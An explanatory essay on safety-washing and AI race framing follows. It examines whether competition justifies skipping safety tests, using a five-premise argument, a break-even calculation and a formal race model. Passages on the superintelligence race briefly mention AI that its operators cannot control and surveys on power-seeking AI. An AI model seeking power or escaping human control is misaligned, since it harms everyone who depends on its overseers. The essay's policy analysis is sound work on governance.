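# Safety-washing and the use of competition to justify skipping AI safety measures

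## What safety-washing and race framing mean

Safety-washing is presenting work, policies or statements as making artificial intelligence (AI) safer when they do little to reduce the risk in question. Race framing is describing AI development as a contest that someone must win, and offering that as a reason for or against a decision. Companies and governments use both when answering calls for caution, saying that the safety work is already being done or that a rival is close behind and there is no time for it.

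Many of these replies come from frontier developers, or from people speaking on their behalf. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A safety framework is a policy that a developer writes and publishes on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card, which some developers call a "model card", is a report that the developer writes and publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or safeguards.

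### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Whitewash is a paint, and by the 17th century the word also meant covering up faults. In 1986 the environmentalist Jay Westerveld adapted it into "greenwashing" to describe companies that promote a false eco-friendly image. The standard example is a hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels to save the planet, which also reduces the hotel's laundry.

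The AI version, ethics washing, got its name after companies, governments and institutes began publishing ethical principles for the technology and critics suspected that some of these were only for show. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 of the major guidelines and concluded that they mostly do not affect the decisions of people in the field. He thought that guidelines from industry do, however, suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself without specific laws, and that they can calm public critics while the criticised practice continues.

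Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 documents Hagendorff compared. He noticed that the most common topics were those for which engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes. None of the 21 discussed existential threats from AI. That omission doesn't prove bad faith, since Hagendorff wrote that "real" experts found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. But a long list of respectable principles can still leave out the risk a particular critic is asking about.

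The best-known account of "safetywashing" is Adam Scholl's short post *Safetywashing* (2022) on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. It opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Scholl says Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. He acknowledges in a footnote that the figures come from a book hostile to the company and may be misleading, but he confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. Scholl saw money and attention flowing into AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and expected more and more people to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. His one example from AI was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world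 and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did harm, but said he had read only its website.

Scholl was not the first to use the word. A commenter under his post remembered hearing it a lot in AI ethics circles in 2018. In January 2023 another writer posted a very similar warning on the Effective Altruism Forum, which they had drafted before noticing Scholl's. It listed things to look out for, including a company that sets up a safety team, features it in the press and gives it little power. The research paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later applied the term to safety benchmarks.

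### The dispute over intent

Accounts of safety-washing differ on whether the term implies lying. The 2023 post defined it as misleading people, which sounds like an accusation. Scholl took a looser view. He thought the most central cases of greenwashing involve deception, but that some hotel signs are made by people who earnestly care, and that the signs probably help the environment a little.

LessWrong users later argued the point. One described safety-washing as research at an AI company that leans, possibly without the researcher noticing, towards whatever suits the company's finances and reputation. Another worried that people hear the word as an accusation of bad faith and stop listening, and thought a term for the accidental kind would be more useful. A third thought blame was deserved either way, arguing that someone whose safety research gives a tobacco company cover is responsible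 for that, however sincerely they have talked themselves into the job.

Defining safety-washing by its effect is better for an outside observer, mainly because evidence can help show how the work affected the risk. A legislator cannot find out what a research director privately believes, and the director may not know either. A safeguard that does not work also leaves the public equally exposed whether its makers were cynical or hopeful. Under this definition, however, the term "safety-washing" no longer identifies who behaved badly, so any evidence of deception needs to be stated separately.

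A harder objection concerns the effect itself, because experts disagree about what makes an AI system safe, whereas an inspector can measure a factory's emissions. One reader of the 2023 post feared that the word would be used to attack anyone who favours a different approach. His example was a researcher who finds the arguments for human extinction flimsy and works on faulty medical diagnosis or sexist output instead. That work isn't safety-washing if the researcher describes it accurately. The definition refers to "the risk in question", and work on sexist output does reduce the risk of sexist output. It becomes safety-washing when somebody offers it as evidence that the model will not help a user build a weapon. This distinction doesn't settle cases where competent people disagree about whether a technique reduces the very risk that its makers name. It is more accurate to call such a technique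 "unproven".

### A race, and the statement that there is one

Rivals are in a race when their incentives reward speed, so that whoever is slower loses something. Race framing is talk of such a race used to justify a decision. Either can exist without the other. For example, two companies can race without talking about it, and a minister can announce a race when nobody else is competing.

The distinction between the race narrative and an actual race goes back at least to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They assessed the risks of both, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis, since research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talent and states such as China were announcing ambitions for world leadership.

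One risk of describing AI development as a race is that the description can come true. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe the mechanism, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One state speeds up out of fear, the other sees this as a threat and speeds up too, and each round of spending looks like more proof that the race was real. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and they warn the United States against provoking it into doing so.

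Developers can also go fast, and say they are racing, without being in a race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) grants that AI developers do both, but doubts that going fast is clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds. She compares this to a room of chess champions playing aggressively when there is no tournament. Whether a race exists depends on what a developer stands to gain by going fast and whether it could keep that gain.

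Race framing means describing AI as a competition in order to motivate a change, so not every mention of a race counts. *Mainframes*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition, and sorted them by purpose. Most explained the state of the world, while others motivated a change or criticised the description itself. The Americans who most often used such descriptions to motivate change came from the tech sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The study covers only three outlets and its data are old, so its categories are more useful than its counts.

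The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, then uses that race as a reason to call for removing barriers to innovation. Race framing can also support restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter export controls on advanced chips, arguing that China could otherwise get powerful AI first, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

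A claim of urgency is narrower than race framing. It is the claim that a developer or a country must forgo a particular safety measure because a rival would gain from the delay. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, came close to making one when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson). But he didn't specify a safety measure or the length of the delay in that sentence, so there is little to check.

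### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military arms race between states separately from the commercial race between corporations. This separation is justified because dozens of private firms are competing to build AI tools, and that competition is largely commercial, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), even the existing race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) is mostly between American companies.

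The difference matters because different people bear the loss. If one Californian company spends two months on tests and another overtakes it, its shareholders are worse off, but the country may be no weaker. If a hostile state overtakes the country, every citizen has a stake. A speaker who switches from companies to countries therefore makes a contest between companies seem to have the stakes of one between countries. A sentence in Grace's 2023 TIME article shows this switch. Setting out the case for racing in order to dispute it, Grace gives a lab in China as an example of the "more reckless lab" that might overtake a careful one.

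Mark Zuckerberg used race framing when he testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook's handling of its users' data. According to Transformer, he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies and argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". "We" could mean Facebook, since the competitors are companies, but "strategic" suggests the United States. This ambiguity lets the sentence imply that limiting Facebook's use of facial recognition would harm the country, without an argument for why. There may be such an argument, and Transformer allows that some who talk this way are true believers with legitimate concerns. A listener can replace "we" with "Facebook" to see how much of the reason remains.

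### How the two practices fit together

Taken literally, the two replies contradict each other, because a company that has done the safety work has no need to say it lacks the time. Yet both lead to the conclusion that nobody should require anything more. Hagendorff described legislators getting that message from ethics guidelines. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and AI firms reaching the same conclusion on national security grounds. A race may put real pressure on developers or may just give a "convenient alibi" to those that neglect safety, as Arbel and Tokson observe, and the two cases look much alike from outside.

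Suppose a developer's system card reports thorough testing of whether its model could help with biological weapons, and in the same month its lobbyist tells a committee that mandatory outside testing would let a rival take the market. These positions can be consistent, because internal and outside tests are different measures. The committee can still ask what outside tests would add. If they would add nothing, the developer should be able to show why its own tests suffice, and the argument about the rival is irrelevant. But if outside tests would add something, the safety work is unfinished, even if the system card suggests otherwise.

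### Three invented cases

Suppose a team at a developer builds a filter that makes a model decline rude requests. The team believes that politeness is a first step towards a model that refuses to help with weapons, and the company's system card lists the filter under protection against weapons. Outside testers find that the filter makes no difference to whether the model helps with weapons. This is safety-washing, even though nobody lied, because the company presented the work as reducing a risk that it does not reduce. The research itself was not safety-washing, and the company would have presented it correctly if the card had listed the filter under rudeness or reported that it failed against weapons.

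In another company, a third-party evaluator needs ten weeks to test a new model. The company's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match its present capability, is six weeks, and the rival will release without any such test. The chief executive says that the company would lose its largest customers if it waited. Her claim of urgency is true, and it is also race framing, so the term can't be an insult. She would be safety-washing only if she also told the customers that the model had passed a test it never took. The truth of her claim does not settle whether to skip the test, because the loss of customers to a rival is a different quantity from the danger of an untested model.

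Suppose a third chief executive cancels the same test because his analysts say a foreign rival is three months behind, when the real gap is eighteen months. He believes them, but his claim of urgency is still false, and an observer who asks only whether he is sincere will accept it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes a real parallel in the Manhattan Project, where some of the best scientists of their generation rushed to build an atomic bomb in the mistaken belief that they were racing Nazi Germany, and later regretted it. According to the Bulletin, better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project. The hypothetical executive also needed better intelligence, and he could have asked his analysts how they arrived at three months.

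## The argument that competition justifies skipping a safety measure

A claim of urgency often comes as one sentence. A chief executive might say, "We can't wait ten weeks for an outside test, because a Chinese company is right behind us." Five things have to be true before that is a good reason to skip the test:

1. A rival is close, so it could take the lead during the delay.
2. The rival's lead would be worse than the speaker's own.
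3. This measure costs enough time to matter.
4. The lead that the developer keeps by skipping the measure lasts long enough to be useful.
5. No cheaper way of keeping the lead exists.

An observer's first step is to write the claim out in full like this. The executive stated the first premise, hinted at the second and gave a figure for the third. She left out the last two, perhaps because she has not thought about them.

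The argument needs every one of its premises. If the Chinese company is two years behind, a ten-week delay won't let it overtake. If the rival is a nearby company that runs the same tests, its lead would hurt the executive's shareholders and hardly anyone else. If the testers can work while engineers prepare the launch, the test may delay it by only a few days. If the rival will catch up a month later anyway, skipping the test gains one month, and the executive has to explain how she would use it. If the company could protect its lead by guarding its models against theft, it can do that and still run the test.

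Even if all five premises are true, somebody still has to weigh the danger of losing the lead against the danger of the untested model.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest case for staying ahead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, the American-led coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth technology, a lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. It destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. A lead of a few months might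 be enough in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves.

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator who controlled robot soldiers and police, which would never rebel, could stay in power for good. In 2024 he judged that Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American labs. But he expected China to catch up once its leaders understood the stakes, by building power supplies and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

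Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety. He thinks a developer may need to delay for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it can control its systems. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead on this delay, while a country two months ahead would have no margin. He calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because each government would fear that the other was about to break out of it.

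This reasoning does not justify skipping safety measures in general, because it values the lead partly as time to spend on safety. Someone who cites Aschenbrenner to justify cancelling a ten-week test has to explain why those weeks would be better spent later. That is possible for some measures, since a pause is probably worth more when systems are at their most dangerous, but it is hard for protection against theft, which Aschenbrenner himself wanted urgently. His plan also relies on the leader being willing to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that he assumes the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

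In the same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended that the government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The recommendation uses race framing, but it isn't a claim of urgency, because it doesn't name a safety measure that the country should give up. The government could fund such a programme and keep every test in place. Public funding might even be one of the cheaper ways to keep a lead, which would weaken the argument for skipping tests.

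### How long a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but disputes what follows from it. He argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the doctrine that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He says the doctrine rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed can produce a long-lasting lead ("durable lead", premise 4), that rules slow developers enough to matter ("low drag", premise 3), and that arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away ("net strategic benefit", premise 2).

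Abiri disputes that a lead in AI would be durable. He cites a public ranking on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in the thirteen months to February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the narrowing to the many ways AI knowledge spreads. Researchers take their methods with them when they change jobs, developers publish many of their models, hackers steal secrets, and the cost of using a model falls so fast that a latecomer needs far less money than the pioneer.

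Defenders of racing reply that leads were short in the past because people did the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out their reasoning. Once AI systems do most AI research, the developer with the best systems also improves them fastest, so a small gap grows until nobody can close it. Anthropic made a similar prediction in a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on, saying that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the main critics of race framing, also finds it plausible that the leader's advantage could at some point become permanent.

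Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, was sceptical of such a runaway process because computing power often limits progress, and better ideas alone don't supply more of it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI engineers. Abiri's figures don't show which view is right, because they describe a period when AI had not yet automated AI research. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

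Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension, which a listener can point out without taking a side on any of this. Evidence that a rival closes gaps within months supports premise 1, because the rival could soon be level, but it also counts against premise 4, because a lead the developer saves today will be gone in months too. An intelligence explosion would remove the tension, because leads would be short-lived until some threshold and permanent after it. But then the speaker has to argue that the threshold is near. If it is five years away, a month's lead gained now will probably disappear long before then.

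### Whether safety rules slow developers down

Abiri disputes the low drag assumption by arguing that good rules often speed companies up. Most of his evidence comes from outside frontier AI. IBM reported that it spent 58% less time clearing outside data because of shared standards for recording where data came from. In Britain, financial companies that tested products in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial supervised by the regulator, reached the market 40% faster than those that went through standard authorisation. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992.

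The British and American cases show that regulators can run a procedure well or badly, but not that a procedure is faster than having none, which is the comparison a developer makes when it asks to skip a test. The drug company, for example, still waits 9.9 months for a review. The British figure may also overstate the trial scheme's effect, because companies that enter such a scheme may have been quicker or better organised from the start.

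Abiri thinks environmental regulation provides perhaps the strongest evidence. He cites a pooled analysis of 58 international studies, which he says confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. He also credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with starting the electric car revolution that produced Tesla. But the mandate pushed carmakers towards a new product they could sell. Testing whether a model helps with weapons doesn't give the developer a new product in the same way. Carmakers also had years to adapt, while the dispute in AI is often about weeks or months.

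A review that Abiri cites in a footnote concludes more cautiously that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies. Applied to AI, this suggests that safety rules would produce better safeguards with little loss of competitiveness. That helps Abiri's case, but it doesn't suggest that regulated developers would reach the frontier sooner. Abiri also presents a figure as early evidence from AI-specific regulation, but it comes from a survey about digital assets, in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth.

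Abiri's evidence from China is more relevant, and it supports both sides. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for AI services offered to the public, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE-Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri uses the delay to show that Chinese companies are regulated too, which weakens the complaint that American rules would give them an advantage. But the delay also shows that a check before release can take half a year. Abiri answers that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

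He also accepts that badly designed rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. That is a fair reply to people who say all oversight is ruinous, but a company could still be right that a particular measure would take too long, because that measure may be one of the slow ones. The cost of the main American safety bills of 2025 seems small. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates that they would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of proposals perhaps another 1%. This is a rough figure, based partly on asking people who work in AI labs.

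### Whether a rival's lead would be worse

The last assumption Abiri tests is about security, and he considers three periods. His near-term worries are disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices. He argues that labels showing where a picture came from, duties to disclose how platforms recommend content, and liability for harm all depend on regulation. He worries that over the next few years AI will help more people make biological weapons, and that in the long term nobody will control the most capable systems. He says deregulation removes the tools that would reduce the danger in each period.

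A defender can answer that American rules do not bind everyone. A foreign intelligence service could make its fakes with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Abiri recognises that nobody can withdraw such a model after release, and takes this as a reason for international rules. Much of his near-term evidence also has little to do with claims of urgency. Requiring social media platforms to label pictures doesn't delay the release of a frontier model, so a developer can't cite a foreign rival as a reason for an exemption.

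Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of the race itself. First, the United States could lose. Second, racing could provoke a war, because governments might hand launch decisions to machines to save time, misjudge a balance of power that can't be measured by counting missiles, or strike first out of fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Third, people could lose control of superintelligence altogether. Rendall and colleagues think a race would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for China and the United States to cooperate on it.

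They acknowledge doubts about the risk of war. It is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computing work that looks harmless, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's supporters also reply that the first two risks arise as soon as China races, whether or not the United States does. If so, slowing down would make an American defeat more likely without removing the danger of war.

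Loss of control bears most directly on premise 2. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, it matters little which country built it. The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes this position. Its page *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* answers "No", arguing that present techniques don't produce AI that does what its operators intend and that engineers would have no room for the trial and error they usually need. Aschenbrenner agrees that control will be difficult, and concludes that a careful country with time to spare has the best chance of achieving it. The disagreement is partly about whether the extra months would be enough to solve the problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.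 The survey records opinion, and they say that none of these outcomes is a foregone conclusion.

The reply about China assumes that China is racing to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. They think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. Rendall and colleagues have their own doubts about a race, partly because neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The American government has also allowed Nvidia to ship its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing.

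Abiri collects statements by Chinese leaders that sound competitive. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and a scientist writing in the *People's Daily* called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. But these statements are about AI in general and don't mention superintelligence. China can want to lead in AI, as many countries do, without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule everyone else. Alexander says China accepts having models one or two years behind America's for the next decade, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

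This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument, because he never claimed that China was already racing at full speed. He expects it to do so once its leaders see what is at stake, and recommends planning for that now. Public evidence also can't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their judgement to what China says and does in public. But planning for a race can worsen the security dilemma. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account helps to create the dangerous world he describes. If that is right, a government that skips safety measures because China might race makes China more likely to race, and leaves itself with fewer safeguards if that happens.

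None of this evidence helps a developer whose nearest rival is another American company. That developer would have to show that its rival is the more reckless of the two, for instance by comparing the two companies' tests.

### Cheaper ways of keeping a lead

The fifth premise gets the least attention in claims of urgency, although it may be the easiest to challenge. Alexander compares safety rules with exports of computer chips. He starts from an estimate that America has ten times as much computing power for AI as China. If safety laws make training 2% more expensive, America could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, rather than 10 times as large.

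Chip policy affects America's lead over China far more than safety tests do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that without smuggling America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to 10 times, and letting Nvidia sell China the advanced chips then under discussion would cut it to about 2 times. The American office responsible for stopping smuggling had about $50 million a year for its work on chips. A government worried about its lead could increase that budget and keep the safety tests.

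Abiri has less confidence in export controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips that the controls restricted, and Abiri argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. Alexander replies that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones once the chips are counted properly. He also rejects the claim by some of Nvidia's defenders that selling chips to China discourages it from learning to make its own, because China has long bought foreign technology and then copied it. If Abiri is right about the controls, they are a less useful alternative to skipping tests.

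Aschenbrenner and Alexander agree on a less burdensome measure, protection against theft. Aschenbrenner warned that poor security would let China steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, and erase the American advantage. Going faster would then achieve little, because China would get each advance too. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased models against theft, so complying with it could preserve a lead.

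The available alternatives depend on who is making the argument. A chief executive can't change export policy, but she can pay for better security. A senator can influence both. Either might object that the country should use these alternatives and skip the tests as well. It could, but once the alternatives have made the country's lead more secure, skipping a test does less to protect that lead.

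### A break-even test

The premises are matters of degree, so an observer also needs some way of comparing the two dangers. Skipping a check pays only if

(chance that the delay loses the lead × extra harm if the rival leads)

is greater than

(chance that the check finds a serious defect × share of the harm it averts × harm the defect would do).

The harms can be in any unit, such as lives or money, as long as both sides use the same one. Suppose the delay has a 2% chance of losing the lead, and a rival's lead would do 100 units of extra harm. The check has a 5% chance of finding a serious defect that would do 40 units of harm, and finding it in time would avert 80% of that harm. These values are all invented, and the table changes one at a time.

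| Case | Expected harm from delay | Expected harm from skipping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 | Skip |
| Half the chance of losing the lead | 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 | Check |
| Defect as harmful as the rival's lead | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4.0 | Check |
| Check averts only 40% of the harm | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.05 × 0.4 × 40 = 0.8 | Skip |

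With the starting values, the choice changes when the chance of losing the lead falls below 1.6%. Few people could estimate that chance well enough to tell 1% from 2%, so when the two sides are this close, the test mostly shows that nobody should be confident about the choice.

The chance that the delay loses the lead is only the extra chance that the delay adds, so it is easy to overstate. If a rival has a 30% chance of overtaking anyway and a 31% chance if the developer runs the check, the right figure is 1 percentage point. A speaker who uses 30% blames the check for a risk that exists without it. Premises 1, 3 and 5 affect this figure, since it shrinks when the rival is far behind, when the check is quick or when the developer protects its lead another way. Premises 2 and 4 affect the extra harm, which is small if the rival is no more dangerous than the developer and limited to a month's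 worth if the rival would have caught up a month later anyway.

A comparison of the harm from delay with the harm from skipping a safety measure also has to count the same people on both sides. A chief executive who counts her company's lost sales but leaves out the harm a defective model would do to people outside the company has worked out what is best for the company itself. A legislator has to count harm to the whole public, and most of those lost sales are no loss to the public because they go to another firm.

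The test assumes that the rival's speed is fixed, but the rival may respond to a skipped check by skipping its own. The developer would then gain less time than it expected, and the public would face two untested models. The test also looks at one check at a time, which can bias the result in the check's favour. A developer with a twelve-week lead can run one ten-week check and stay ahead, but it can't run two in a row. Alexander considers the possibility that ten measures, each more expensive than he expects, could together change the outcome of a close race. An observer should therefore also apply the test to the whole package of checks, counting all the defects that the package would find.

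An outsider can estimate some of these terms much better than others. The chance that the delay loses the lead depends on how far ahead the developer is and how long the check takes, and there is public evidence on both. The best guide to the chance of finding a serious defect is how often similar checks have found one. The share of harm averted depends on what the developer must do after a bad result. If the developer can release the model anyway, that share may be close to zero, and the developer would be right that the check is a waste of time. Making the result binding would fix this problem.

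The harm from a defect is harder to judge, although an outsider can at least compare it with past accidents. The extra harm if the rival leads is the hardest to judge, because it depends on both forecasts about superintelligence and political values. Someone who assumes this harm is large enough can justify skipping any safety check, because it outweighs every other consideration. During the Cold War some Americans said "Better dead than Red", and Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

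An outsider can leave that term blank and work out how large it would have to be for the argument to hold. With a 1% chance that the delay loses the lead, and the other starting values unchanged, the rival's lead would have to cause more than 160 units of harm, four times as much as the defect. If the defect could help someone start an epidemic, the speaker is claiming that the rival's lead would be more than four times as bad as that epidemic. The outsider can then ask why the speaker believes this, and whether it would still be true if the rival led for only a few months.

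## Why competition lowers safety and why claims of urgency are believed

Many of the figures in a claim of urgency come from the developer that wants to skip the safety measure. How much an outsider should trust these figures before checking them depends partly on the developer's incentives. Competition can push a developer to cut safety even when the developer would prefer not to, and listeners have several reasons to believe a developer that blames a rival.

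### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, so a winner with s = 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

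Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds the other winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the rival stays behind, the rival gets s(1 − e) on average. To win instead, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly what it gets. Overtaking pays if

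s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore can't raise its safety above Δ/e without giving the rival a reason to overtake, and going lower would only add risk. So the leader's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8. The rival gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by staying behind and would get slightly less than 0.4 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety of 0.9, the rival would get 0.45 by staying behind and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The table shows how the result changes with the gap and enmity.

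| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Doubling enmity has the same effect on safety as halving the gap. Exaggerating how terrible a rival's victory would be can therefore do as much damage as exaggerating how close the rival is.

In the model, a developer cuts safety most when its rival is close, so a chief executive who truthfully says that a competitor is about to overtake her company also gives outsiders a reason to look harder at the company's safety work.

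### When the leader gets the gap wrong

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams know the true gap, but their formula also implies that a leader who underestimates its lead makes disaster more likely, whatever the rival does. Suppose the true gap is 0.4 and the leader's analysts tell it that the gap is 0.1. With e = 0.5, the leader cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. The leader gains nothing in return. A rival that is 0.4 behind could not beat a leader with a safety of 0.2 even by dropping every precaution.

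The opposite mistake, overestimating the lead, is less dangerous in this example. Suppose the leader thinks the gap is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, so it chooses a safety of 0.8. A rival that sees this can win with a safety of just under 0.7. The leader then loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 30%, compared with 80% if the leader had known the truth. The leader is also better off losing, because the rival's fairly safe victory is worth 0.35 to the leader, while its own reckless victory would be worth 0.2.

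That last result depends on enmity. A leader with e = 1 gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would rather know the true gap and win at terrible risk. Someone who thinks a hostile country's victory would be as bad as losing control of AI is in this position. A citizen who cares more about avoiding a disaster than about which company wins should be more afraid of an understated lead.

### Whether to publish estimates of the lead

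Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can raise the risk. They compared situations in which the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The results depend on µ, the highest capability a team can have. When µ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little to gain from a small cut in safety, because the cut probably won't change who wins. But a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead.

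Disaster is always least likely when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, but it isn't always most likely when all capabilities are public. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when the teams know nothing, 78% when each knows only its own capability, and 67% when all capabilities are public.

Publishing an accurate estimate of the lead can therefore do harm if it reveals that two developers are level, since the formula then gives a safety of zero. It helps if the developers had believed the race was closer than it is. In the earlier example, correcting the leader's estimate of its lead from 0.1 to 0.4 would raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.8.

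Developers can no longer be completely ignorant of their rivals' progress, because anyone can compare the AI models they release. The choice is usually between publishing a careful estimate of how close a rival is and leaving people to rely on whatever figure a developer or politician circulates. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that publishing is better when the circulating figure exaggerates how close the rival is. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams would need to agree to slow down.

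### What can make safety pay

In the race model, low safety hurts a team only if it causes a disaster. Real companies have other reasons to be careful. A bank won't buy a model that leaks the bank's customer records, and a court may make the developer pay for the leak. Both pressures work best on faults that customers notice. They are weaker for catastrophes, because customers can't easily tell whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon, and no company could pay for the harm from an epidemic.

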